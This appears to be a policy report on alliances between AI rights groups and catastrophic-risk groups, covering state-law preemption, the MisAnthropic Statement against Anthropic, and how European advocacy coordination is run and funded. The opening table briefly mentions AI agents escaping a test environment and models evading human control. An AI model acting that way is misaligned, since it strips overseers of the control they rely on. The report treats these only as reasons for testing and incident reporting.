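| Shared demand | Use to rights groups | Use to catastrophic-risk groups | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Finding discrimination or error before an employer or welfare office relies on a system | Finding out whether a model can help build weapons or evade human control | Which systems the testers examine first, and whether a bad result blocks release |
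| Incident reporting | A record of wrongful arrests, dismissals and refusals of benefits | Early warning from near misses, such as AI agents escaping a test environment | Whether the public can read the reports or only security officials can |
| Liability | Compensation for people whom a system has harmed | A reason for developers to take care before a disaster, since nobody could pay for one afterwards | Whether the developer or the organisation using the system should pay |

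If a government funds 20 independent tests a year and the testers use them all on the most powerful models, nobody will check the software that screens job applicants. A joint demand for "independent testing" would hide that choice until the regulator made it, and the losing side might then feel cheated. Campaigners could avoid this by asking for two testing programmes with separate budgets, though that would cost more.

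The other argument for an alliance is that both camps face the same opponents. Leading the Future, a network of American political funds, had raised more than $100 million by August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour faster AI development and opposes those who don't, whichever harm they worry about.

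Alternatively, the two camps can stay separate but friendly. Each runs its own campaigns, avoids attacking the other in public, and shares useful information. They act together only when a particular bill matters to both. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement benefits from this sort of variety. Some of its members block roads, and others file shareholder resolutions. The public disliked Insulate Britain's road blockades, but home insulation became a much more prominent issue, and moderate groups then won policy changes.

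The climate example also shows the weakness of keeping the camps separate. Rogers thinks variety works there because everyone agrees on one goal, slowing and reversing global warming. Film writers striking over AI clauses, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers studying superintelligence have no such shared goal. She suggested they might find one if they met regularly. Without meetings, nobody is responsible for noticing when one camp's proposal, such as a licence that only large firms can afford, would harm the other.

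### Recruits who came for other reasons

People with both kinds of concern already belong to PauseAI. A director of its Australian chapter estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The chapter tries to keep its core message to politicians and journalists about extinction. When somebody raises data centres, volunteers stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction. PauseAI US accepts members with any worry about AI, provided they support its proposed solutions.

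Groups that fear different harms can work together as long as members don't need to hear their own concern in the group's public message. At the London march in February 2026, PauseAI's organising director, Irina Tavera, spoke about autonomous weapons, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. The choice made tactical sense because Social Change Lab had found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. That finding may also explain why the speech left out extinction, an omission that one supporter in the crowd thought was a mistake.

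Transformer's essay on "normies", meaning ordinary people outside the field, argues that catastrophic-risk groups should go much further. The March 2026 protest at AI companies' offices in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Yet in an NBC News poll, voters felt worse, on balance, about AI than about ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The essay suggests that everyday worries lead to the larger ones, because someone who fears losing a job to AI already fears losing control to it. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw large protests, and that an alliance with the people who care about these issues is the only way to match the industry's money.

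Leicht replies that such a movement would become an "omnicause" and that lawmakers would leave extinction risk out of whatever they passed. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organised groups will shape the result whether or not safety advocates are among them. McCoy is more convincing on turnout. But nobody has yet shown that people who march about jobs will also press for limits on superintelligence, and the argument for expansion depends on some of them doing so.

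Some critics of the AI industry whose main concern isn't extinction are also coming to see public support as necessary. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, says in *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* that her organisation focused heavily on government policy but now thinks this work will fail unless people build power from below. She wants the public to see AI as something that affects their material lives.

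Social Change Lab reached a similar conclusion about both camps. *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a civil society response that is small, concentrated in the Global North, and divided between people focused on present harms and those focused on extinction risk. It calls for more coordination and for funding that helps people organise locally. Its account of the split is more useful than its figure that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding, because companies spend so much on data centres and chips that almost any advocacy would look tiny by comparison. Some campaigners go further, and the essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* claims that almost no major safety organisation besides PauseAI has tried building coalitions. The Future of Life Institute's signature on the European rights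 groups' 2021 demands is one counterexample.

### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The United States had no general federal law on AI, so the clause would have removed most of the existing rules. The Israeli news site ynet (2026), summarising a Politico investigation, attributes the clause to technology companies' influence with the Trump administration.

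The opponents had little else in common. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised a letter signed by more than 100 organisations, including unions, civil rights groups and consumer advocates. Child safety campaigners, musicians' representatives and groups concerned with catastrophic risk, such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also objected. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, and 17 Republican governors later did the same.

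All of them wanted Congress to delete one clause, each to protect a different law. Colorado had a law against discrimination by automated systems, and Tennessee had one against cloning singers' voices. Catastrophic-risk groups were supporting bills in California and New York on the most powerful models. The clause's opponents never had to decide which of these laws were good, or whether a strong federal law should one day replace them.

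On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1, a margin that exaggerates how easily its opponents won. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a weaker version with the clause's main sponsor and then abandoned it. After that, the clause was probably lost, and few senators wanted to go on record in its favour. Republican governors defending their own powers may also have influenced Republican senators more than any campaign group could. Still, the opposition was so broad that the clause's supporters could not easily dismiss it as a cause of the left or of people afraid of superintelligence.

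The industry tried again within months, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported. The more serious test came in autumn 2026, when somebody leaked a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden some state laws on AI safety but left child protection, whistleblower rules and the courts' ordinary liability law to the states. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said any override should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard, and he promised to revise the text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft contained no such standard. A better bill could divide the groups that won in 2025, because some catastrophic-risk groups might reasonably give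 up state laws in return for strict national rules on powerful models, while rights groups would gain little from the trade.

After the 2025 vote, a narrower alliance turned to elections. It brought together consumer advocates, antitrust organisations, technology policy veterans and AI engineers who had grown rich from the technology they feared. According to ynet, its organisers succeeded by turning an abstract fear of extinction into concerns about lost jobs, children's safety and data centres near people's homes. Groups favouring regulation spent $44.4 million on the November 2026 midterms, while pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million.

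*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide that separates AI politics into six camps, warns against treating that $44.4 million as one movement's money, because it combines safety groups with populist ones. The two populist groups in its count, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost, though some would have lost anyway in a good year for Democrats. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. The results support McCoy's view that everyday concerns mobilise voters, but they do little to ease Leicht's worry, since a Congress elected partly on data centres has no particular mandate on superintelligence.

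### The statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The three-sentence statement accuses the company of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, of using safety branding to attract investors and staff, and of weakening its safety pledges while lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

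The MisAnthropic Statement launched with about 90 signatories, some of whom had never appeared on the same list before. They included the heads of PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI, CeSIA and the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction longer than almost anyone. Signatories near the other end of the debate included Émile Torres, a philosopher known for attacking longtermism and effective altruism, Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence evaluates AI systems, and Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law. The chief executive of the Authors Guild, which represents writers, also signed, as did several advocates of open-source software and Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Hendrycks said the signatories "disagree on almost everything", according to Constantin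 (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*.

The list includes nobody from EDRi, Access Now, AI Now or a trade union, which a European campaigner would notice. Everyone signed as an individual with a job title, so their signatures did not commit their organisations to anything. The group was closer to the signatories of a joint letter than to the coalition CAIS called it, and its rights side consisted of a few prominent people.

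CAIS backed its charges with specific evidence. Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* cites the company's share prospectus, which describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude model helps build the next. The company had also dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The accusation about its lobbying on bills in California and New York is more open to dispute, because Anthropic says it has called for regulation for years.

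The signatories agreed on whom to blame but proposed no remedy. Their statement doesn't call for a pause, a law or an inspection, and it doesn't mention surveillance, discrimination or jobs. It could not have taken a position on a pause without losing either PauseAI, which wants one, or Verdon, who opposes one. The phrase "self-serving regulation" is also ambiguous. An accelerationist can take it to mean rules that hold back Anthropic's rivals, and a safety campaigner can take it to mean rules too weak to hold back Anthropic.

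*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks) reports that the share sale went ahead, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever, and that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. The National reported in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had urged investors to think twice. Investors had only one day's notice, so most large ones had probably already decided. The statement won publicity for an argument, which may have been all its organisers expected, but it contained no proposal for officials to adopt or reject.

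Anthropic's donations make further joint action harder. The company gave about $40 million to organisations linked to Public First, a network that campaigned in the midterms for candidates who support regulation. Groups that work with the network have a reason to avoid a statement that calls its donor reckless, while some signatories would see accepting the money as proof of their point. To go beyond a statement, the signatories could back a specific bill requiring outside testing of every leading developer. The accelerationists would be the first to leave, but most of the rights advocates and catastrophic-risk groups on the list could probably support such a bill.

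## What coordination services do advocacy groups need, and how do they work?

Groups that have agreed on a demand still need someone to call the meetings, follow the timetable and draft the letter. A coordination service is one person or organisation doing this kind of work for many groups at once. Since 2021 several researchers have asked campaigners, mostly in Europe, what help they lack. Campaigners mention money and specialist skills more often than coordination, but small groups could share much of the specialist help they want.

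### What groups say they lack

In 2023 the European AI & Society Fund wanted to know whether civil society was ready for the AI Act to become law. Nine organisations that had worked on the Act answered a survey for the Center for AI & Digital Policy's *Making the AI Act work* (2023).

| | Ready | Somewhat ready | Not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Funding | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Coordination | 0 | 9 | 0 |

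All nine organisations that replied rated their coordination "somewhat ready", which is hard to interpret. The Center thought that the groups worked well together and routinely exchanged information, so the answer may mean that their coalition suited a campaign in Parliament but had no plan yet for standards committees and 27 national regulators. The groups may also have chosen the middle answer to be polite. The Center listed 23 leading organisations in an annexe but did not name the nine that replied, so readers cannot check which kinds of group are missing.

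The Center also expected groups to need different skills as the law moved from negotiation to enforcement. It rated campaigning a high priority during the final negotiations and a medium priority afterwards. It rated strategic litigation (bringing court cases chosen to settle how a law applies) a low priority at first and a high priority once enforcement began. A group with two policy officers cannot replace them every two years, so these changing needs are one of the better arguments for sharing specialists.

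Other evidence on skills is similar. Civil society members and academics interviewed for the European AI Fund's *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?* (2021) most often prioritised investigation and strategic litigation. The interviews do not show how they would have ranked coordination, which is not among the nine kinds of expertise the Center later adopted from that work. Stiftung Mercator (2024), a German foundation, found that digital rights groups needed stronger campaigning and communication skills and a better understanding of how digital policy is made.

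The European AI & Society Fund and Civitates, a pooled fund that supports European democracy, concluded in *Closing the expertise gap* that too few organisations could investigate technology for themselves. The study was small, with the European AI & Society Fund's *Terms of Reference* (2025) offering at most €13,500 for about 20 days of work, but grant applications suggest the same gap. When the fund asked in 2025 for projects that would hold people to account for harmful uses of AI, only 44% of the 325 proposals mentioned a legal framework, according to its *How ready are social and tech justice organisations to test and use*. The fund could not tell whether applicants did not know the new laws or lacked the lawyers to use them.

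The shortage of staff time is clearest in *Beyond Code* (2024), a master's project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. Ki, Long and colleagues approached 17 organisations that had followed the AI Act or the Council of Europe's AI convention, and interviewed six. Interviewees could not afford to travel to meetings, their staff had to cover several subjects at once, and drafting amendments required expensive legal help. All six organisations took part in the negotiations, so the study does not cover any that the obstacles kept out.

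Two sources deal with coordination directly. Iwańska and colleagues, in the 2024 report that ECNL wrote for the fund, opened their recommendations with it. They wanted structured ways for civil society to deal with the AI Office, with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI used by EU bodies, and with national regulators. They also recommended:

- regular links between groups working in Brussels and in national capitals;
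- separate coordination for technical standards and for litigation, and continued support for Protect Not Surveil's work on migration;
- a joint approach to choosing civil society candidates for the Advisory Forum;
- a map of which groups were already active, which work had funding and where the gaps were.

ECNL suggested that a few organisations meet the head of the AI Office to discuss only how civil society would take part, leaving the substance for later. It thanked members of EDRi's AI coalition and of Protect Not Surveil for their help, so its advice draws on people already in coalitions. ECNL is itself a coordinator, so it stood to gain if funders followed the advice.

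BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke in 2025 to about 30 people in think tanks, research groups and grassroots campaigns, mainly in Britain. They coordinated through group chats, monthly meetings and one-off conversations, and most did not know what other organisations were doing. One person said groups sometimes made incompatible demands, which made the government think civil society could not agree and made it easier for the government to do nothing. BlueDot's writer knew of no explicit effort to coordinate the British groups but invited corrections.

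Funders paid for much of this research, and people who hope for a grant have a reason to stress shortages. The European studies drew mostly on organisations close to the rights groups, and BlueDot drew mostly on people in AI safety. Nobody appears to have asked both groups the same questions. Neither BlueDot nor Ki and colleagues describe interviewing a trade union. Researchers have also tended to ask what groups lack, and have seldom asked what they would give up to get it.

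### Why a hub saves time, and what it costs

Suppose 20 groups are working on the same law, and each wants to know what the other 19 are doing. If every group talks to every other, they need 190 links (20 × 19 ÷ 2). They need only 20 if each group talks just to a coordinator who passes on what matters. A 21st group would then add one link instead of 20.

The table converts this into staff time, assuming that two people talk for 15 minutes a month, a coordinator spends five hours writing a summary, and reading it takes half an hour. The estimate for the group call includes two hours of the coordinator's time for preparation and notes.

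| Arrangement | Each group's time per month | Coordinator's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of groups talks | 4 hours 45 minutes | None | 95 hours |
| Each group talks to a coordinator, who sends a summary | 45 minutes | 10 hours | 25 hours |
| All 20 groups join a one-hour call | 1 hour | 3 hours | 23 hours |

The call and the summary take about the same time but suit different purposes. On the call, each group has an average of three minutes to speak and hears the others directly. With a summary, a group can tell the coordinator something in confidence, but it learns only what the coordinator chose to write down.

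This makes the members dependent on the coordinator. If that person leaves or the grant ends, all 20 links disappear. If the 20 groups were connected directly and one closed, the other 19 would still have 171 links between them. The coordinator's mistakes also reach every member. Officials may start calling the coordinator instead of the members, who then lose their own contacts.

A second coordinator reduces the risk of depending on one. If both keep in touch with all 20 groups, that makes 40 links, still far fewer than the 190 needed for every group to contact every other, and either coordinator could carry on alone. EDRi and Access Now jointly ran the AI Act coalition, and four organisations coordinated Protect Not Surveil. They may have had other reasons for sharing the job, but the arrangement gives members some protection if one coordinator drops out.

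Not every group needs to hear from every other, so 190 overstates the saving. Friends of the Earth Europe, which works on AI in farming, told the European AI & Society Fund that it struggled to work with other grantees because their subjects were so different. Friends of the Earth Europe held an online event for more than 150 people, which helped create an informal group on data and AI in European farming. That small specialist hub was probably more useful to it than a place on a general call.

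There can also be too many hubs. *Strength in small numbers*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how the Centre joined three new technology policy coalitions in about a year, each with its own meetings. The Centre thinks a coalition can get a group into discussions it could not join alone and help officials find organisations worth knowing. But it warns that these introductions help only if the organisation is strong enough to follow up, and that pooling effort does not make the field larger.

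### Regular calls

The main benefit of a regular call is that members learn of developments early enough to act, such as a vote moving forward by a week or another group preparing to publish on the same subject. The host needs a fixed slot, a short agenda, a rule about what people may repeat outside, and a note of who promised to do what. Grantees of the European AI & Society Fund used its joint learning grants partly for policy coordination meetings, and found the grants a great help in coordinating on the AI Act. The Center for Existential Safety holds monthly calls for leaders of groups working on catastrophic risk.

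The British groups had monthly meetings too, yet most of the people BlueDot spoke to did not know what other organisations were doing. Perhaps the meetings left no written record, or the people who knew most did not attend. Small groups may also lack the time to attend, and one grantee said it had missed some of the fund's events for this reason.

Monthly calls are too slow for the busiest weeks of a negotiation. Interviewees told Ki and colleagues that when the Council of Europe moved the drafting of its AI convention into working groups, most of which met in private, civil society heard the results at plenary sessions and had very little time to agree on a response. A messaging group and a short call on the day a text appears are likely to work better.

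### Policy tracking and shared intelligence

An interviewee in the Geneva study said that just following the AI Act took a lot of effort, because the EU institutions often did not publish amendment deadlines or announce when a decision was near. One person can do this tracking for 20 groups almost as easily as for one.

Much of this information can be public. EDRi and Access Now kept their websites up to date on the Act, and Health Action International wrote blog posts on what it meant for the health sector. The Centre for Future Generations has a tracker of how the EU's technology laws are working in practice. ECNL's 2024 report came with a list of every implementation step named in the Act, with the responsible authority, the timing and what civil society could contribute. People share leaked drafts and officials' private doubts only with those they trust, so a coordinator usually needs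 an open channel for dates and public documents and a closed one for confidential information.

Trackers go out of date quickly. ECNL expected almost the whole AI Act to apply by 2026, but the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems. A group that planned a court case around the old dates would have had to start again. Trackers that follow one law at a time can also miss what it shares with others. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, both use the idea of "systemic risk", yet Iwańska and colleagues found that most groups working on the two laws operated in silos.

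### Joint positions and signatures

Once the specialists have agreed on the text of a joint position, the coordinator opens a sign-up form, chases replies and publishes the signed position. An important part of the job is refusing changes after organisations have begun to sign.

Precise wording lets officials act on a demand and lets small groups see exactly what they are supporting. For example, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, the 2023 letter to the AI Act negotiators, named the exemptions they should remove.

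Groups can use the same process to gather evidence. In June 2024 EDRi's AI coalition sent the Commission legal analysis and examples of AI systems that the Act's bans should cover. Preparing such a submission takes more work than signing a letter, but it is probably more useful to officials writing guidelines.

Joint texts can draw objections when too narrow a range of groups writes them. SaferAI, The Future Society, the Future of Life Institute and two other organisations wrote a joint contribution to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how the makers of large models can meet their duties. ECNL thought a broader range of groups should comment on it, because the part on assessing risk did not start from fundamental rights. Catastrophic-risk groups and rights groups could have debated this before the text went to officials, but nobody was responsible for bringing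 them together.

Open letters may also be losing their effect. One interviewee told Ki and colleagues that letters achieved nothing when the Council of Europe closed its drafting sessions. The Centre for Future Generations believes campaigns and open letters have become less persuasive in Brussels as politicians have grown wary of new regulation.

### Legal and technical analysis

Groups told Ki and colleagues that they could not afford to keep technical experts on staff full-time. Some experts volunteered, and academics often helped, but they had other work and could not always respond in time for a deadline. If several groups pay for a specialist together, that person can be available when deadlines come up.

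A coordination service can be as simple as one organisation comparing two laws so that the others don't have to. In October 2025 about 20 grantees of the European AI & Society Fund met as the AI Accountability Community of Practice, a group for people trying out ways to hold governments and companies responsible. According to the fund's *How the AI accountability Community of Practice helps collectively shape the direction*, the Center for Democracy and Technology advised them to use the GDPR where they could. People can claim compensation under the GDPR, whereas under the AI Act they can complain to a regulator that has no obligation to deal with the complaint.

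Testing real systems is harder and can have more effect. Civitates' *Bridging the Tech Funding Gap* gives the example of Reversing.works, which revealed in 2024 that the delivery company Glovo was tracking couriers outside their shifts and keeping hidden scores on them. In 2026 AI Forensics documented that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was generating sexualised images of women and minors. The two funds say that research on Grok, and on gender bias in Facebook's job advertisements, led regulators to act. A union or a children's charity can cite such findings without repeating the tests.

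A shared expert has to choose whose question to answer first. If ten groups each want a system tested before the summer and there is time for only three tests, the other seven groups may wonder why they contributed. A coordinator can publish the queue and the reasons for its order, but some groups will still be disappointed. A mistake in a shared legal memo also spreads to every group that uses it, so a second lawyer should read the memo before it goes out.

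### Message testing and polling

BlueDot gave polling as an example of waste. One organisation may pay for an expensive survey of public attitudes to AI risk while others run campaigns without knowing the results exist. If five groups each commissioned a £10,000 poll on similar questions, they would spend £50,000, when one larger poll might have cost £15,000.

Rights groups have asked for similar help. In 2023, grantees of the European AI & Society Fund told it that they were short of skills and money for communications. The fund's *Cultivating our collective strength* (2025) describes a two-day meeting in Brussels where 80 grantees and funders discussed sharing which framings groups had tried and which had worked. In 2026 the fund began to pay for tests of framings. Its *Call for proposals* invites groups to try new ways of talking about AI, and those selected will compare which stories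 have the most effect.

A single message for both camps would be difficult to write. Several of BlueDot's contacts wanted to present AI safety as a route to the benefits of AI, because politicians can more easily champion "safe AI innovation" than the prevention of extinction. At the Brussels meeting, rights groups named the "innovation vs regulation" narrative as one of their two main obstacles, and they would probably see a "safe AI innovation" message as a concession to it. The two camps could still share polling data and write their own messages from it.

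Groups have reasons to keep results to themselves. A poll showing that a campaign's favourite argument fails is embarrassing and useful to opponents. A coordinator could collect findings under a rule that members may use but not publish them, though one leak would make members reluctant to contribute again.

### Strategy workshops

Future Matters, the Berlin consultancy that proposed an international network, also helps organisations with strategy one at a time. The list that Future Matters published in 2023 has ten services, which fall into four kinds:

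- choosing goals, the decision-makers to influence, and the policy to back when several compete;
- writing persuasive messages, preparing people for the media, and picking audiences;
- making strategic plans, fitting programmes to goals, learning from past campaigns, and planning for failure;
- improving coordination between groups, building coalitions and helping them to reach consensus.

Only the last kind is strictly a coordination service, since the others mostly help a single client. Future Matters offers training days, advice by phone or email, and meetings of one to two hours every week or two, with research in between. By late 2023 it had completed about 80 projects. It had given an AI safety group media training and criticised several organisations' strategic plans. Clients paid for most of the work, and donations let it help some that could not pay. The On Think Tanks directory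 of policy institutes lists it in 2026 with 13 staff and more than 90 clients to date.

Future Matters said it worked only with clients who seemed committed to reducing catastrophic or existential risk, so it apparently would not have accepted a group concerned only with welfare algorithms.

The European AI & Society Fund and Civitates have run workshops that bring many of their grantees together. The European AI Fund's *Mosquitos can take on elephants* describes one for 40 people. After a joint meeting in November 2022, six grantees began to work together on health, including a patients' organisation, an anti-racism network and EDRi. They later called for patients to have control over their data under a new EU law on health records. Five grantees helped to plan the 2025 meeting, and outside facilitators ran it, which probably made it easier for people to raise problems.

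Still, the hosts of these events also award the grants, and few people will discuss a project's failure with someone who may soon decide whether to renew its funding, even though the fund presents its annual meeting as a chance to discuss the community's needs outside a grantmaking relationship. Workshops can also end with a plan that nobody has time to carry out, so the last hour is best spent assigning tasks and setting deadlines.

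### Training and matching with experts

Training helps organisations that know a community or subject well but not the law. ANEC taught consumer and civil society groups how to take part in writing AI standards. The European Patients' Forum trained 20 members and staff on what AI could do for healthcare and how biased data could harm patients. Newcomers to EU policy found the fund's workshops on lawmaking particularly useful.

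The European Network Against Racism learned that vocabulary can drive people away. In its first two roundtables on AI, it tried to start from subjects its members already worked on and connect them to the technology. A trainer who opens with risk categories and conformity assessments may lose the people whose experience the campaign needs.

Matching groups with experts suits tasks too specialised for a training course. Iwańska and colleagues proposed a network of public interest technologists, people who use technical skills on behalf of non-profits, and wanted funders to match them with groups on "well-defined tasks". The tasks need to be well defined because an expert could probably find out in a few weeks whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men, but a request for general help with AI has no clear end.

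Groups seldom find unfamiliar partners without help. In 2025 the fund encouraged organisations from different sectors to apply together, but many partnerships were still between similar organisations from similar sectors. It then invited the successful partnerships to join the community of practice, partly to build connections across sectors. Training can also be lost through staff turnover, since a group with one policy officer loses all of it when that person leaves.

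### Links between Brussels and national capitals

National governments decide much of what the AI Act means in practice. They appoint most of the regulators and can either authorise police to use live facial recognition within the Act's limits or ban it completely. In 2024 ECNL saw Ireland and Sweden moving towards authorisation, and Germany and Austria as possible candidates for stricter rules. Groups in Brussels know the text of the law but lack national groups' knowledge of the ministry, the language and the local press.

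Umbrella organisations already connect the two levels. PICUM, ANEC, the European Patients' Forum, the European Network Against Racism and the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance all told the European AI & Society Fund that training their members had helped. At the anti-racism network's roundtable in Greece, participants concluded that migration and digital rights groups needed to talk more so they could jointly demand openness about AI at the border. The fund's *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart* announced ten grants for work on the AI Act, partly to strengthen national networks.

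Advocacy groups based outside Brussels have to pay for travel, and they also have fewer chances to build relationships with policymakers. An interviewee in the Geneva study described exchanging WhatsApp messages with parliamentary assistants, a kind of access that takes years of meeting people in person. Larger organisations sometimes introduce smaller ones to their contacts, and these introductions are among the most valuable services a Brussels coordinator can offer.

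A national group that supplies Brussels groups with case studies and signatures but gets only a newsletter in return will eventually stop replying. Brussels groups can help in return by raising national problems with EU officials. Access Now, the consumer organisation BEUC and the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group, did this when they wrote to the Commission and governments about the independence of the new national regulators.

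### Burnout, lawsuits and harassment

At the 2025 meeting in Brussels, grantees were eager for time to deal with the strain of their work, and an author who writes about activism led a session on burnout. Participants also asked for help with strategic lawsuits, which companies or officials bring to exhaust critics with legal costs, whether or not they expect to win. They discussed how to prepare for growing hostility to civil society in parts of Europe.

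Public accounts describe this need better than they describe any service that meets it. A shared service might keep a lawyer on call, hold a reserve for legal costs, train staff to handle threats and online abuse, and arrange cover so that people can take leave during a campaign. If 40 groups each paid a little every year, together they could afford a lawsuit that would force a four-person group to close.

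Confidentiality is the main difficulty with shared support. Someone close to collapse, or an organisation facing a damaging claim, may not want a coalition partner to know, let alone a funder. An outside provider that reports only how many people it has helped would be easier to trust. If members are exhausted because coalition work has been added to their other duties, shared support also does little about the cause.

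### Services that inform and services that commit

Most of these services only provide information. A group can read the tracker, attend the training or join the community of practice and still say whatever it likes. Others work only if members commit to acting on the result. A joint position fails if signatories contradict it soon after, and an agreed slate of candidates for the Advisory Forum fails if other members apply anyway.

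| Service | What a member has to accept | Who asked for it | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular calls | Keeping confidences | British groups that spoke to BlueDot | The AI Act coalition; leaders of catastrophic-risk groups |
| Tracking and intelligence | Keeping confidences, for the private part | Interviewees in the Geneva study complained of the work | Readers of EDRi's, Access Now's and Health Action International's updates |
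| Joint positions | Standing behind the text | ECNL; interviewees in the Geneva study | Signatories of the AI Act letters |
| Legal and technical analysis | A place in the queue | People interviewed in 2021 and 2024 | EDRi's AI coalition; the community of practice |
| Polling and message testing | Sharing its own results | Grantees at the 2025 meeting; BlueDot's contacts | Few groups on a shared basis, before the fund's 2026 programme |
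| Strategy workshops | Time, and sometimes a share of the plan | Clients who approached Future Matters | Future Matters' clients; grantees of the two funds |
| Training and matching | Time | Grantees who wanted to learn about AI and other areas of law | Consumer and patients' groups |
| Links with capitals | Answering requests from the other level | ECNL | Members of the umbrella organisations |
| Burnout and lawsuits | Trust in the provider | Grantees at the 2025 meeting | Little public record |

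It is easier to persuade groups to join information services, since a new member risks little more than its time. These services also let groups that disagree share a hub. A catastrophic-risk group and a rights group can use the same calendar, and both benefit from guidance on how to file a complaint.

But American safety advocates found that knowing about a disagreement does not settle it. Groups that make incompatible demands, like those BlueDot heard about, also need an agreed way to choose between the demands.

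## Who pays for coordination, and what do funders ask in return?

Coordination is hard to fund because nobody can claim the result as their own. If 20 groups evenly split the cost of a coordinator at €60,000 a year, each pays €3,000, but any of them can leave the others to pay and still benefit. Outside funders struggle to show what their money achieved. A foundation can point to the ruling after paying for a court case, but after paying for a coordinator it has a list of calls and a letter that other people signed. If the coordinator takes credit for a win to please the funder, the members who did the lobbying lose that credit.

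Membership dues cover only a small part of the cost of coordination. EDRi collected €121,124 from its members and observers in 2025, about 5% of its €2.47 million income and an average of roughly €1,800 from each of the 68 organisations in its network. It spent €584,115 on network development and governance alone, nearly five times what it collected in dues. Dues still matter because they give members influence over the secretariat that grants do not.

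In one year, sixteen foundations supplied 72% of EDRi's income, and companies gave another 17%. The largest single donor was a company, Vodafone Germany, which gave €250,000, even though the usual argument for philanthropic money is that it keeps campaigners free of corporate ties. But Vodafone's donation was only about a tenth of EDRi's income, which limited what the company could demand.

### A pooled fund

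The European AI & Society Fund is the main pooled source of money for European groups working on AI. According to its *About Us* page, it has awarded €13.6 million from 20 foundations to organisations in 27 countries since 2020. An earlier version of its website gave a total of more than €14.5 million, so the figure is best taken as approximate.

Pooling solves a coordination problem among funders. A foundation that cares about migration or democracy may have no staff who understand AI. Through the fund, it shares one team and one set of applications with the other funders. In the fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation says that taking part helped Hewlett understand global trends and fit Europe into its own grantmaking. The 18 partners committed €10 million in 18 months.

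Most of the fund's support for coordination comes through grants made mainly for other purposes. The fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* describes the latest round of Build grants, which pay for a group's core capacity over two years. EDRi received €120,000 for its AI coordination group, its part in leading Protect Not Surveil, complaints and court cases under the AI Act, and new work on the environmental impact of AI. Even if EDRi spent the whole grant on coordination, €60,000 a year would cover less than two-thirds of the cost of the member coordinator in Future Matters' budget.

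Some grants help coalitions indirectly. The European Disability Forum, which had relied on digital rights organisations for guidance, used the fund's money to employ a full-time AI policy officer. A partner with its own expert can contribute more to a joint position and recognise when it is wrong.

The fund has smaller pots for urgent work. In 2025 it started a €10,000 Collective Action Fund, which helped several organisations respond together to facial recognition at Hungary's Pride marches. It also commissioned an independent legal academic to identify the provisions most worth defending in the Digital Omnibus, so that each group did not have to find its own lawyer. *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports record demand for the fund's €5,000 grants for learning and wellbeing. Twenty-nine grantees asked for one, and about a fifth of the requests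 concerned wellbeing at work. These grants are among the few publicly documented services aimed at burnout.

The fund's briefing *Standing up for safeguards* (2026) asks other funders to do more of all this. It argues that groups need flexible and predictable money because legislative timetables change without warning, and that funders should pay for the infrastructure that lets groups share knowledge and avoid duplicating work. Staff of two grantees, EDRi and the Ada Lovelace Institute, contributed to the briefing, so it is good evidence of what recipients want but weaker evidence that the approach works. It says that grants to coalitions in six countries have "noticeably grown the power of those movements" but gives no measure of that growth.

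### Regranting

A large foundation can hardly justify the paperwork for a €6,000 grant, but a network can because it already knows the applicants. EDRi began a regranting pilot in 2025 and says it helped 16 members, although its accounts list 14. The total rose from €85,300 in 2024 to more than €200,000.

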